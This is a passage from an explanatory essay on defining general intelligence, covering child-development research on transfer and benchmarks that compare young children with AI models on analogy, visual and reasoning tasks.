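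| Solves half the problems at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Solves only problems harder than 5 | 5 | 7.07 | 0.14 |

Infinite generality means only that the test-taker never fails a problem easier than one it can solve. A system that solved every problem up to difficulty 1 and none harder would have infinite generality but a capability of 1, so it would not be very intelligent.

Agents with the same average score can differ in generality. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe two agents that each get 62.5 per cent of the same set of questions right. One gets some questions right in all six tasks, so it looks more general, but it fails every question in one subject area, however easy. The other fails two tasks completely but consistently does well on easy questions. By their measure, the second agent is more general.

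They also applied the measure to real results, including a test in which 48 people and 12 computer programs completed series of letters. Two programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet did very well overall but were less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series of the kind they were built for and failed simple series of other kinds. With systems this brittle, the difficulty of a problem is a poor guide to whether the system will fail it. On a set of simple reward-learning tasks, however, learning programs were more general than people of similar capability.

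In a maze test with 496 people, the correlation between capability and generality was 0.03, so the two can vary independently. About 13 per cent of participants did worse on easier mazes than on harder ones.

All these results depend on how one measures difficulty. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers is trivial for a calculator and very hard for a person without paper. Researchers can derive difficulty from the problem itself, such as the size of a maze, or from how many test-takers fail it, but the second measure depends on who takes the test. The experiments also measured what the test-takers could already do, not how well they learned. A program that had memorised the answers to all the easy questions would therefore count as highly general.

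### Not behaving stupidly

Stuart Armstrong compared the Turing test to a school inspection with predictable questions. When readers challenged him to propose a replacement for Turing's criterion, he gave a non-mathematical definition. His *General intelligence test* (2013) defines a general intelligence as one that "doesn't perform stupidly in a novel environment". A judge needs to check only whether the machine has areas of stupidity, not how well it does on average. In the example with three environments, the specialist's worst score is 0 and the generalist's is 0.6, and swapping the weights changes neither score.

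A worst-case standard is especially vulnerable to the no-free-lunch objection, because for any agent, a cleverer being could design an environment that punishes exactly what that agent does. Armstrong accepts this and concludes that truly general intelligence is impossible, that generality is a matter of degree, and that whether to call people generally intelligent is a matter of taste.

Armstrong's readers challenged both halves of his definition. One imagined a world in which whatever has happened before becomes less likely to happen again, so that people who learn from experience would presumably behave stupidly. Another replied that people would notice the pattern and adjust. A third pointed out that people fail in far more ordinary situations, such as looking for a typo in a web page's code. Others complained that "stupidly" was undefined. One reader suggested it could mean failing to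 achieve a substantial part of one's goals, which brings the definition back towards Legg and Hutter's. Armstrong admitted that his idea was not yet well defined.

Defining intelligence as the absence of stupidity identifies a fault that averages miss. MYCIN's advice on the cholera patient was stupid, whereas its failure to recognise a new bacterium was only unhelpful. But a program that said "I don't know" to every question would never give stupid advice, so the definition must also require some minimum competence.

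### The claim that human intelligence is specialised

Premise 2 would be hard to defend if nothing, including people, had general intelligence. LeCun made that claim on a podcast in late 2025, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*: "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion." Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect".

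Goldfeder and colleagues argue that evolution prepared people for a limited set of tasks that mattered for survival, such as moving about and understanding what they see. People adapt superbly within that set but poorly outside it. They say Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards, since writing a program that plays far better is not particularly difficult. Many animals can do things people can't, such as finding their way by echoes. In their view, people don't notice their own limits because they cannot perceive what they are missing.

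In a reply that Elon Musk endorsed, Hassabis said that LeCun confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argued that a human brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. According to a news report on the trading platform Webull, he also granted that every real system is specialised to some degree, and pointed to chess, science and engineering as the inventions of a species that evolved to hunt and gather. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

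The example of Carlsen is weak because it concerns how well he plays chess, while generality concerns how many other things he could do or learn. Chess programs play better than he does, and a program may, like Deep Blue, be unable to do anything else. Chollet has better evidence for the same conclusion. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. They are excellent at shape puzzles in two dimensions, worse in three, and practically helpless in four.

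Chollet compares human intelligence with physical fitness. Human bodies evolved for running on the African savannah, yet people climb Everest and swim the Channel. They would still die almost anywhere else in the universe. Similarly, human intelligence extends well beyond the tasks that shaped it, to algebra and piano-playing, but does not come close to covering every conceivable task.

Hassabis and LeCun therefore disagree more about the word "general" than about people. Goldfeder and colleagues call Chollet inconsistent for describing human intelligence as general only in a limited sense. But ordinary uses of "general" have limits too. A general hospital, for example, does not treat horses. Premise 2 requires only that competence carry over to a wide range of unfamiliar situations, so it can be true even if that range is limited.

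The critics' proposal is close to the premise. Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to outperform people at anything people do and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns new skills. They describe this as most similar to Chollet's definition, except that they reject human performance as the standard. They don't define "useful", so their proposal also depends on someone's choice of tasks.

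### What a scripted chatbot and a lookup table would score

All four definitions exclude ELIZA, as a definition of general intelligence should. They differ on whether they also exclude Block's imaginary machine, which stores a reply for every possible hour-long conversation.

| Definition | ELIZA | Block's table of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Fails, because it doesn't adjust its replies to rewards and would do about as badly as an agent acting at random | Fails, because it can only converse, but a larger table covering enough environments would pass |
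| Chollet | Fails, because its author supplied all its skill | Fails for the same reason, however large the table |
| Hernández-Orallo and colleagues | Fails, because it cannot do even easy sums | Could pass on typed questions, since only the answers count |
| Armstrong | Fails, because it responds stupidly to most requests | Passes in conversation and fails elsewhere |

Legg and Hutter defend their verdict by saying that if a machine succeeds in an enormous variety of environments, they do not care whether it uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. This is reasonable for someone who wants a powerful machine, but less satisfactory as an account of competence that carries over, because nothing carries over from one table entry to the next. One of Armstrong's readers made this point by arguing that a table carved in stone could hold all the knowledge needed to pass the Turing test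 and still have no adaptability.

Chollet describes a harder case, a program that stores each situation it meets in practice with a good response, and treats a new situation like the most similar stored one. It does learn, and it can handle small variations. With unlimited practice it could master any video game. It still scores poorly by his definition, because it needs an enormous amount of experience and fails when a situation differs much from everything it has stored.

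Chollet's definition therefore gives the strict reading of premise 2, since only his depends on whether the developers had already prepared the system for a problem. That makes it the hardest definition to apply to a language model, because the model's score depends on how much of each solution was in its training data, which nobody has a way to calculate.

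## How young children carry what they know into new situations

Turing's plan to program a child's mind and then educate it relied on his belief that such a mind contains very little. In his 1950 paper, he compared it to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". Premise 3, that young children's competence carries over to unfamiliar situations, could be true even if he was wrong about how little the mind contains. But a child's success at a new problem is hard to interpret without some idea of what the child already knew.

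### What children start with

Many developmental psychologists think the notebook arrives with some pages filled in. Elizabeth Spelke's term for their contents is core knowledge, meaning a few basic expectations that infants have very early and that later learning builds on. They concern four things:

- objects, which hold together, continue to exist when hidden and do not pass through one another
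- number, since infants can tell very small quantities apart and larger ones roughly
- agents, such as people and animals, which act to reach goals
- space, including distance, direction and the shape of the surroundings

Chollet counts these among the priors that all people share.

Infants can't say what they expect, so researchers time how long they look at things. In *Learning in Waves* (2001), the journalist Bruce Bower describes an experiment in which a researcher puts two ducks behind a screen and then adds a third. Babies look longer if the raised screen reveals four ducks than if it reveals three, and some investigators conclude that they have a basic ability to count. The psychologist Robert Siegler doubts that anyone knows what a long look implies about a baby's mind.

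Two-year-olds readily solve the psychologist Jean Piaget's hardest hiding games. But *Predicting the outcomes of physical events* (2000), which tested their grasp of solidity and support, reports that they fail some other searches that seem to depend on core knowledge. One possible reason is that reaching for something takes self-control as well as knowledge, so a child may have an expectation and still fail to act on it.

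Children can also apply a sound expectation in the wrong place. Keen (2010), in *Problem Solving in Young Children*, describes a device invented by Bruce Hood in which three tubes cross on their way down to three cups. When Hood dropped a ball into one tube and asked three-year-olds to find it, they typically searched the cup directly below the opening, even after he had tried to train them out of it. They expected the ball to fall straight down, a rule that works almost everywhere but fails here because the tubes divert the ball. Keen's group later gave three-year-olds a single cup to put under the tube where they thought the ball would come out. Children whom the experimenter first asked to imagine the ball rolling down the tube were right 63 per cent of the time. Children who heard only "Look!" were right 40 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 33 per cent.

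### Toddlers and rakes

To test transfer, Chen and Siegler (2000) put a toy in the middle of a table, out of reach of 86 toddlers. About half the children were roughly one and a half years old, and the rest were about a year older. Each child could use any of six tools. In the set that Bower describes, only a rake worked. The others included a striped rod, a toy cane with no handle and the cup end of a ladle, and each was either too short or lacked the head needed to drag the toy in.

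Each child had three tries. An experimenter then demonstrated the right tool to some of the children, chosen at random, and gave others a hint by pointing at it. The rest got no help. All the children had two more tries, then repeated the procedure with a second toy and set of tools. Nobody got help with the third toy, so to choose well, a child had to recognise what mattered about the tools in a set she had never seen.

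Most toddlers chose fairly sensibly from the start, preferring tools with a long shaft and some kind of head. By the third toy, two-and-a-half-year-olds who had received a demonstration or a hint usually picked the right tool and rarely tried anything else. The younger toddlers also benefited, especially from demonstrations, but often went back to earlier tactics such as pleading with their mothers for help. Chen and Siegler concluded that toddlers' ability to apply what they had learned to a new problem depended mainly on whether it had the same structure as the earlier one, though superficial features also had an influence.

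Simpler transfer may begin even earlier. In *From beyond to within their grasp*, 13-month-olds watched someone get a toy in two steps, then used the same method on problems that looked different. Ten-month-olds transferred the method only after several examples, or if the problems looked much alike. *Flexibility in Problem Solving* found transfer at a later age. Children under two and a half could not use a solution they had learned ten minutes earlier on a problem that looked different, but children between two and a half and four and a half could, even after 24 hours. The tasks probably differed in difficulty, so it makes little sense to look for one age at which transfer begins.

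### Machines, wizards and causes

To test children on something new to them, Gopnik and Sobel (2000), in *Detecting blickets*, built a machine that lit up and played music when certain objects were on top of it. They showed two-, three- and four-year-olds that an object called a "blicket" set off the machine. The children then saw which other objects set it off and had to say which of them were also blickets. In another task, the children were told which objects were blickets and had to predict which would set off the machine. The objects' colour and shape could suggest the wrong answer.

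Even the two-year-olds sometimes named an object by what it did instead of how it looked, and sometimes used its name to predict what it would do. The children rarely called something a blicket if it had accompanied the lights without causing them. But appearance still influenced them. Some wrongly remembered similar-looking objects as having had the same effect on the machine.

Early research on children's causal learning relied on middle-class children in North America and Europe. Wente, Kimura and colleagues (2017) gave a causal learning task to 435 people, including low-income four- and five-year-olds in Peru and the United States. These children learned from the evidence much as those in earlier studies had, so the ability doesn't seem to depend on a middle-class upbringing.

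Preschoolers often have trouble seeing that two different pairs of things are related in the same way. *Transformations and transfer* (Goddu, Lombrozo and Gopnik, 2019) reviews decades of experiments in which three- and four-year-olds preferred things that looked alike or belonged together. In one, children matched a bicycle with a pair of round eyeglasses instead of a scooter. In another, asked what goes with paper as an axe goes with a tree, they chose a pencil over scissors.

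Goddu and colleagues suspected that children would do better if they saw the relation as the result of an action. A child saw a card with a small apple and a large apple, then one with a small dog and a large dog. She had to choose between a small die beside a large die, which shows the same change, and an apple beside a flattened apple, which shows a familiar object. Half the children heard that a wizard called Gwen had turned the first thing on each card into the second. The rest saw the same cards without the wizard and chose the one that went best with the first two. Each child made six choices, so guessing would average three correct. Later groups saw animations instead of cards.

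| What the children saw | Average number of choices, out of 6, that matched the change |
|---|---|
| Cards, with the wizard | 3.96 |
| Cards, without the wizard | 1.13 |
| Animations, with the wizard | 4.38 |
| Animations, without the wizard | 1.96 |

With the cards, three-year-olds who heard about the wizard did no better than guessing, and most of the success came from the four-year-olds. With the animations, the two ages did equally well. The children might have preferred a new object to one they had already seen, so Goddu and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same object in both choices. The children still chose the right change more often than not. In another version, a wizard who had made things bigger could either shrink the die or flatten the apple. The children chose shrinking the die 73 per cent of the time, which suggests they had concluded that this wizard changes sizes.

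This is good evidence that preschoolers can carry an abstract relation over to new objects, but the conditions were favourable. The examples came immediately before the question, and the child had only two answers to choose from. Even so, she was wrong about a quarter of the time.

In harder analogies, young children fall back on association. Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024) report in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?* that children tend to complete "dog is to doghouse as chicken is to" with "egg" instead of "chicken coop". Help from adults also improves their performance. Goddu and colleagues describe an experiment in which preschoolers who saw two examples with the same made-up name chose the matching relation only 27 per cent of the time. When the experimenter also asked them to work out why both examples were "jiggies", they chose it 72 per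 cent of the time.

### A small room and a large one

The psychologist Judy DeLoache was studying toddlers' memory when she accidentally found a limit on their ability to apply what they know to a new situation. Her Scientific American article *Mindful of Symbols* describes a miniature she built of a room in her laboratory, with furniture covered in the same fabric. A child watched her hide a toy dog, Little Snoopy, in the model, and was then asked to find Big Snoopy, who was "hiding in the same place in his big room". Three-year-olds ran in and found him. Most two-and-a-half-year-olds ran in just as cheerfully but had no idea where to look.

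The younger children failed to use the model as information about the room. They remembered where the small toy was, since they could go back and find it 80 to 90 per cent of the time, and they could point to the piece of furniture in the room that matched each one in the model. They didn't lack motivation either, since DeLoache and Sharon (2005) report in *Symbols and Similarity* that they did equally badly when the person hiding in the room was their own mother.

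DeLoache argues that the task is hard because a child has to think of the model in two ways at once, as an attractive toy and as something that stands for the room. She tested this with Kevin Miller and Karl Rosengren by convincing two-and-a-half-year-olds that a machine could shrink a room. A child who believes this has only one room to think about. In *The Credible Shrinking Room*, these children were much better at finding the hidden toy than children who had to treat the model as a symbol.

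The idea also predicts that a less interesting model should be easier to use. In *Dual Representation and Young Children's Use of Scale Models*, DeLoache (2000) put the model behind a window so that the children could not touch it, and their success rate roughly doubled. Letting three-year-olds play with the model first made the task harder.

| Version of the task | Age | Found the toy on the first search |
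|---|---|---|
| Standard model and room | 3 | 75–90% |
| Standard model and room | 2½ | 15–20% |
| Furniture in the model and room looks less alike | 3 | 21% |
| Larger space only twice the size of the model | 2½ | 70% |
| Model behind a window | 2½ | 54% |
| Pictures of the room instead of a model | 2½ | nearly 80% |
| Two identical models | 2½ | 51% |

A three-year-old's success at finding a hidden toy falls from about 80 per cent to 21 per cent when the furniture in the two spaces no longer looks alike. In a machine, that drop would count as brittleness. More similarity doesn't always help, though. DeLoache and Sharon expected children to do best when the two spaces were identical, but the children did worse than with merely similar ones, partly because they confused the two spaces and partly because they kept searching where the last toy had been.

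But children can often get past such a failure through experience, whereas someone would have to rewrite MYCIN or ELIZA. DeLoache reports one example of transfer, in which two-and-a-half-year-olds do well with the standard model if they have first succeeded at an easier task of the same kind.

### Adapting and combining solutions

In Chen and Siegler's experiment, a child who had learned to look for a long tool with a suitable head could use the same rule on every set. Children do much worse if they have to modify what they have learned. Keen and a colleague gave children aged 30 to 32 months a clear tube with a toy stuck in the middle and three rods, only the longest of which could push it out. The children chose the right rod first on about 70 per cent of trials. In the next task, the rods were all the same length, but each had a crosspiece that stopped it from going all the way in, so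 the child had to judge how much of each rod would fit inside. The children then chose correctly on only 45 per cent of trials, and trial and error did not teach them the new rule. When the crosspieces were at the ends of the rods and the overall lengths differed, the children did as well as before.

Combining two known solutions is harder still. Keen describes an experiment in which 16 three-year-olds practised pulling a ball closer with a rake and pushing a toy out of a tube with a rod. Immediately afterwards they saw a toy in the tube, with the rod out of reach and the rake close by. Without help, only four used the rake to get the rod and then the rod to get the toy. Six more did so after hints such as a tap on the rake and the words "This might help". Five needed a full demonstration, and one never succeeded.

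Even a skill that children practise every day may not carry over to other objects. Keen's group tested eight infants weekly and found that they gradually learned to pick up a spoon efficiently whichever way its handle pointed, but never did so consistently with other tools. Making a tool is harder than choosing one. Rawlings and Legare report in *Toddlers, Tools, and Tech* that most children fail at simple inventions, such as making a hook to lift a basket out of a tube.

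Adults have the same difficulty when two problems look very different. In a 1980 experiment, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked college students how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy the healthy tissue on the way. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Some students had just read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along many roads, because a large force on any one road would have set off mines. Most of them could apply the story to the tumour only after the experimenters suggested that it might help, because they hadn't noticed that it was relevant.

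Most adults have general intelligence yet fail to notice such analogies, so a fair test for a child or a machine can't require unprompted far transfer. It should also record whether the test-taker had a hint, since solving a problem without one is a different achievement.

How people learn a solution also affects how widely they can apply it. Bower describes research by Martha Alibali on third and fourth graders learning to solve problems such as 3 + 5 + 4 = __ + 4. Just telling them to add the two numbers that appear on only one side helped them less with new problems involving multiplication than other kinds of teaching did. The children who did best on those problems had tried several strategies and improved gradually.

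### How unfamiliar the problems were

A sceptic can object that none of these problems was really unfamiliar. A three-year-old has been awake for about 12,000 hours, and has spent much of that time handling objects and watching other people handle them. She also has whatever abilities she inherited through evolution. The toddlers had not seen the laboratory's rakes before, but they had already pulled and dragged things. The children did not know Gwen, but they had often seen people act on things and change them.

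The objection is correct about the children's experience, but it doesn't refute premise 3, because a learner with no prior knowledge would have nothing to carry over. Chen and Siegler chose at random which toddlers received a lesson, so the groups had similar histories, and a few minutes of teaching caused the difference in how they did on the third toy. Earlier experience cannot explain that difference, though it probably explains why a few minutes were enough.

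The wizard experiments are weaker evidence on this point. Gwen's story taught the children nothing about apples or dice, so it probably worked by making them use an ability they already had.

The objection matters more when someone compares children with machines. Chollet's definition divides by priors and experience, and nobody knows how to put a number on either for a three-year-old. A child who masters a new tool after one demonstration has learned quickly from it, but she may not have learned efficiently once her priors and earlier experience are counted.

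Premise 3 is therefore true of near transfer. From about two and a half, children can readily take a solution they have just learned and use it on a problem that works the same way but looks different, particularly if they can see what causes what. They are unreliable when they have to adapt the solution, combine it with another or notice for themselves that it applies. Researchers know much less about far transfer in children. In a review of the research, Chen and Klahr called the use of ideas in very different contexts after a long delay "virtually unexplored".

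The four-year-old with the unfamiliar latch would very likely try several sensible actions, as the toddlers with the rakes did. It is less certain that she would think of jar lids without a hint.

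## Children and AI models given the same problems

A four-year-old who twists a latch because jar lids twist has to see the latch, know something about lids and connect the two. A machine may fail the same problem at any of these steps. It may misperceive the problem, for example by misreading a picture, or lack knowledge that the problem takes for granted. It may also perceive the problem correctly and have the knowledge it needs but not apply it, which is a failure of transfer. Only a failure of transfer counts directly against a machine under premise 2, because a person with poor eyesight or no schooling can still have general intelligence.

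Several research groups have given children and AI models the same problems. The children often did much better, but which of these three causes produced the gap can't be determined from the scores alone.

### Letter puzzles in three alphabets

Stevenson and colleagues tested transfer with a puzzle that Douglas Hofstadter introduced in 1984. It shows one string of letters changing into another, and the solver has to change a new string in the same way. They chose it because it requires very little knowledge and consists of text, whereas models in 2024 still had trouble with picture analogies made for children.

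They wrote each puzzle in the Latin alphabet, in Greek letters and in an invented alphabet of keyboard symbols, which begins `* @ % ! ^ # ~ $ {`. One puzzle looks like this in all three:

| Alphabet | Example | String to change | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin | `a b` changes to `a c` | `g h` | `g i` |
| Greek | `α β` changes to `α γ` | `ζ η` | `ζ θ` |
| Symbols | `* @` changes to `* %` | `~ $` | `~ {` |

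In the symbol version, only the second symbol of the example changes, from `@` to `%`. In the invented alphabet, `%` comes right after `@`, so the rule is to replace the last symbol with the next one. The symbol after `$` is `{`, so the answer is `~ {`. The alphabet was new to everyone, but everyone received it as a list, so a solver who understands that an alphabet is a sequence has all the knowledge the puzzle requires.

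The participants were 42 children aged 7 to 9 from a school in the Netherlands, 62 adults and four language models from 2024. Each person solved five puzzles in each alphabet, with the same five rules in the same order. Stevenson and colleagues gave each model about 55 versions of the set, with the letters shifted along, so they could compare its average with that of a group of people.

| Test-taker | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
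|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children aged 7 to 9 | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

On problems in the Latin alphabet, GPT-4o did nearly as well as the adults and far better than the children. In the symbol alphabet, GPT-4o and every other model did worse than the children. The children made many mistakes, but about equally many in each alphabet, so unfamiliar letters did not make the problems harder for them.

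In the Latin version of one hard puzzle, `c d` changes to `b d`, and the solver has to change `m m n n` to `l l n n`, which means moving backward through the alphabet and noticing that the letters come in pairs. Across the three alphabets, adults answered correctly 81 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for children, 39 per cent for GPT-4o and 20 per cent for Claude.

### Did the models know the order of the symbols?

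A model that can't find the next symbol in a list will fail these puzzles however good it is at analogies. Stevenson and colleagues therefore gave the models each list and asked which letter or symbol came one or two places before or after another. Claude 3.5 did this well, and about equally well in all three alphabets. Its puzzle score still fell from 68 per cent in Latin to 46 per cent in symbols, so not knowing the order of the symbols can't explain the drop. Poor perception is also an unlikely cause, since the model received the puzzles as ordinary text. Claude's result is the clearest case of failed transfer in the study.

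Llama's result is harder to interpret. It could find neighbouring letters in the Latin and Greek alphabets but had trouble doing so in the symbol list, so its 27 per cent may reflect difficulty using the list rather than difficulty with analogy.

In another check, each puzzle used a single rule. All the models could double a letter in any alphabet, which doesn't require knowing the order of the letters, but in the symbol alphabet they had trouble moving backward or moving two places. Stevenson and colleagues conclude that the models did not carry over the idea of an alphabet as an ordered sequence. The researchers suspect that training is partly responsible, because a model that learns to predict what comes next gets little practice at going backward.

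Some of the models' wrong answers were reasonable. The change from `a b` to `a c` could also mean "replace the last letter with c", which turns `g h` into `g c`. Depending on the model, 5 to 21 per cent of answers followed a literal rule like this, while people almost never used one. If literal answers counted as correct, GPT-4o's score across all three alphabets would rise from 65 to 78 per cent, above the children's 66 per cent. Part of the gap therefore comes from which rule the test-taker preferred.

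### What newer models would do with the puzzles

The letter-string result comes from models that are now several generations old. Stevenson and colleagues limited each answer to ten tokens (words or pieces of words), so a model could not write out the list and count along it before answering. Newer models usually reason at length before they answer.

In 2024, Webb, Holyoak and Lu found that GPT-4 could solve puzzles in an unfamiliar alphabet if it wrote and ran a short program that numbered the symbols. Stevenson and colleagues object that children don't do this. But a person who numbers the symbols on paper is using much the same method, and few people would say she had failed to transfer what she knows.

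In the study, larger models also did better than smaller ones, especially with the symbols. Dhole (2026) turned 19 classic experiments from child psychology into multiple-choice questions for *BabyReasoningBench* and called most of them "trivial for modern frontier models". Dhole did not test frontier models, only two small models trained on text suited to children. Even so, the 2024 scores are probably a poor guide to how well the best models would now do with the symbol alphabet.

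### Puzzles that depend on seeing

Later comparisons have mostly used pictures. They test vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *BabyVision*, assembled 388 picture questions of 22 types, drawing on textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development. The types fall into four groups:

- telling similar shapes apart, such as finding the shadow that matches a figure
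- following lines, such as tracing a path through a maze
- understanding space, such as counting the blocks in a stack when some are hidden
- finding the rule in a visual pattern

Sixteen adults with university degrees answered all 388 questions. The best model, a preview version of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, got about half of them right.

| Questions | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
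| All 388 | 94.1% | 49.7% | 34.4% |
| Counting blocks in a stack | 100% | 20.5% | 15.9% |
| Finding which points a line connects | 89.5% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Finding the matching shadow | 100% | 54.4% | 21.7% |
| Finding the rule in a logical pattern | 100% | 67.9% | 67.9% |

Twenty children at each of four ages (3, 6, 10 and 12), all from the same school, took a shorter test of 20 questions in one 45-minute class period. Most of the models scored well below the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than the three-year-olds but about 20 points below the six-year-olds.

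Gemini's mistakes suggest that it often lost track of what was in the picture. In one question, tangled lines run from a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins, and a child can follow each line with a finger. The cup's line leads to the blue bin and the apple core's to the green one, but Gemini switched lines at a crossing and swapped the two answers.

Chen and colleagues attribute such errors to what they call a verbalisation bottleneck. They argue that the models convert a picture into something like a description before reasoning about it, and lose whatever is hard to describe. The models would keep "a red car on a road", for example, but lose the exact curve of a line.

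Some of Chen and colleagues' results fit the explanation. They trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on 1,400 similar puzzles and rewarded it for correct answers. Its overall score rose from 13.1 to 17.9 per cent, but its score for following lines, which are especially hard to put into words, fell from 10.8 to 9.6 per cent. Other results fit less well. If the only difficulty were putting the picture into words, a model that answers by drawing on the picture should do better on mazes. The researchers tested three image generators this way on 280 adapted questions. The best solved 18.3 per cent, and none solved a single maze. The questions and scoring differed from the main test, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that these models have trouble with the picture itself as well as with describing it.

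BabyVision mainly tests perception. Its questions need little knowledge, and they don't follow a lesson or an earlier problem whose solution a model could reuse. Models did comparatively well on the pattern questions, which also require reasoning. A low score on BabyVision is therefore weak evidence about transfer.

### Newer models on BabyVision

The gap on BabyVision closed quickly. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published scores for several newer models that could also run Python programs (Kimi, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 90.5 per cent, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 88.9 per cent and Moonshot's own Kimi K3 85.7 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 81.2 per cent, compared with 14.2 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 in Chen and colleagues' test.

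Python lets a model enlarge or measure part of an image, which can compensate for weak visual perception, and these figures don't show how much of the gain came from Python rather than better models. BabyVision has also been public since January, so some of its questions may be in the newer models' training data. Kimi's table doesn't include children, but Claude Fable 5 is only 3.6 points behind the adults, so it would very probably beat the six-year-olds too.

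Models that have improved on BabyVision may still have trouble with other visual tasks. Kimi reports that the best score on PerceptionBench, its in-house test of basic visual skills, was GPT-5.6 Sol's 59.7 per cent, though there is no human score to compare it with.

### The cat with five legs

*KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 500 multiple-choice questions, 50 for each of ten tasks. The tasks include reading clocks, finding numbers in order in a jumbled grid, fitting jigsaw pieces and tracing entwined lines. Three children aged 6 to 7 averaged 95.32 out of 100. GPT-5, the best of 20 models, scored 67.33, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65.51, and most of the freely downloadable models scored below 40.

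GPT-5 came closest to the children on questions that draw on visual memory, scoring 82 to their 96.44, and was furthest behind on tracking, scoring 48 to their 95.78. Wang and colleagues suggest that the cause is the way most of these models take in images. The model cuts a picture into square patches and processes each patch as a unit. This splits a continuous line into pieces, and the model may join a piece to the wrong neighbour.

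Some errors came from knowing too much. When a picture showed a cat with five legs, models often answered that it had four, relying on what they had learned about cats instead of the picture. Bruce Hood's three-year-olds made a similar mistake when they looked for the ball directly under the opening, because things usually fall straight down. Both the models and the children applied a sound expectation where it did not hold, so they transferred knowledge too readily rather than failing to transfer it.

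KidVis mostly measures perception, but some of its tasks require more knowledge than others. Reading a clock, for example, has to be learned. The models' training data certainly included clocks, so their errors on that task more likely came from misjudging the positions of the hands. The children needed schooling as well as eyesight, and three children are too few to show what six-year-olds can typically do. The scores also do not cover any of the models that did so well on BabyVision in July. The two benchmarks test several of the same skills, so the gap on KidVis has probably narrowed too.

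### Six tasks and 1,547 children

The largest of these comparisons covers knowledge and reasoning as well as perception. Tan, Cardinal and colleagues (2026), in *LEVANTE-bench*, used the answers of 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany to six kinds of multiple-choice question:

- **Vocabulary:** match a word to one of four pictures.
- **Sentence understanding:** match a sentence to one of four pictures.
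- **Maths:** answer questions that range from recognising numbers to fractions.
- **Theory of mind:** work out what a character in a story believes or feels.
- **Matrix reasoning:** choose the picture that completes a three-by-three pattern.
- **Mental rotation:** decide which of two shapes is a rotated copy of a third and which is its mirror image.

The children did not all see the same questions, because the software chose harder or easier ones according to how each child was doing. To compare children with models on the full set, Tan and colleagues estimated how each child would have done on the questions they had missed. The basic formula is

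`P = e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ))`

where `P` is the probability of a correct answer, `θ` is the child's ability and `δ` is the difficulty of the question. A child whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 per cent chance. If the child's ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73 per cent, and if it is one unit lower, 27 per cent. The versions that Tan and colleagues used also allow for lucky guesses. The children's accuracy on the full set is therefore partly an estimate.

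The researchers tested 19 freely downloadable models of various sizes and three commercial ones, GPT 5.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model answered every question at least ten times, with the options in a different order each time. Larger models did better, and the models were strongest in vocabulary, sentence understanding and maths. GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every maths question in the item-by-item comparison correctly. In mental rotation, all the models scored close to 50 per cent, the same as guessing, and even the commercial ones did not do well in matrix reasoning.

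This uneven profile is informative because the same test-takers attempted every task. A model that knows the words and can do fractions doesn't have a general shortage of knowledge, so its failures in mental rotation point to a problem with pictures and space. Tan and colleagues suggest that the image-processing component is weak, and note that specialised vision networks do mental rotation well. Tan's team also shrank every image to 512 by 512 pixels, and the lost detail may have contributed. It is unlikely to fully explain poor vision in these models, because Wang and colleagues used images at least four times as wide and still found large gaps.

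A failure on matrix reasoning is more ambiguous, because the model may have misread the shapes or read them correctly and missed the rule. Giving the model the same patterns described in words would help distinguish the two causes.

The models and the children also did badly on different questions. Children were relatively better at addition and worse at fractions. They were better at rotating flat shapes than solid ones, while the models were better at rotating solid ones. In maths, the children did worst on multiplication and fractions, and the models did worst on counting objects in a picture. A model and a child with the same total score can therefore have quite different abilities. However, in maths and sentence understanding, the smallest models' wrong answers resembled those of less able children, who were often younger.

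### Instructions and wording

None of these studies could give children and machines exactly the same test. Stevenson and colleagues spoke their instructions aloud to the children and called the Greek letters and symbols a "secret code". The models received written instructions and a worked example that the children did not get (if `a` changes to `b`, then `j` changes to `k`). The children saw the Greek letters themselves, while the models got their names, such as "alpha" and "beta".

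Stevenson and colleagues helped the models by trying five wordings and reporting the results of the best one. In the trial of those wordings, the four models' average score ranged from 52 to 74 per cent. The limit of ten tokens per answer worked against the models. Each model got the same wording and limit in all three alphabets, so neither easily explains why its score dropped from one alphabet to the next, although an unfamiliar alphabet may need more working out than ten tokens allow.

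Small models are especially sensitive to wording. In Tan and colleagues' preliminary tests, the smallest Qwen model got anything from 48.2 to 84.1 per cent of the vocabulary questions right, depending on the instructions. It did worst when told to reason step by step. Children are sensitive to wording too, as in the "jiggies" experiment by other researchers that Goddu and colleagues describe. A single score for a child or a model therefore partly measures how well the instructions suited them.

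### Picture tasks turned into text

Researchers can work around a model's poor vision by describing the scene in words. Dhole did this with the 19 classic experiments, including the blicket machine and the Sally-Anne task, in which a child has to predict where a doll will look for something that another doll moved while the first was away. GPT-5.2 wrote 11 questions for each experiment, and Dhole checked them by hand.

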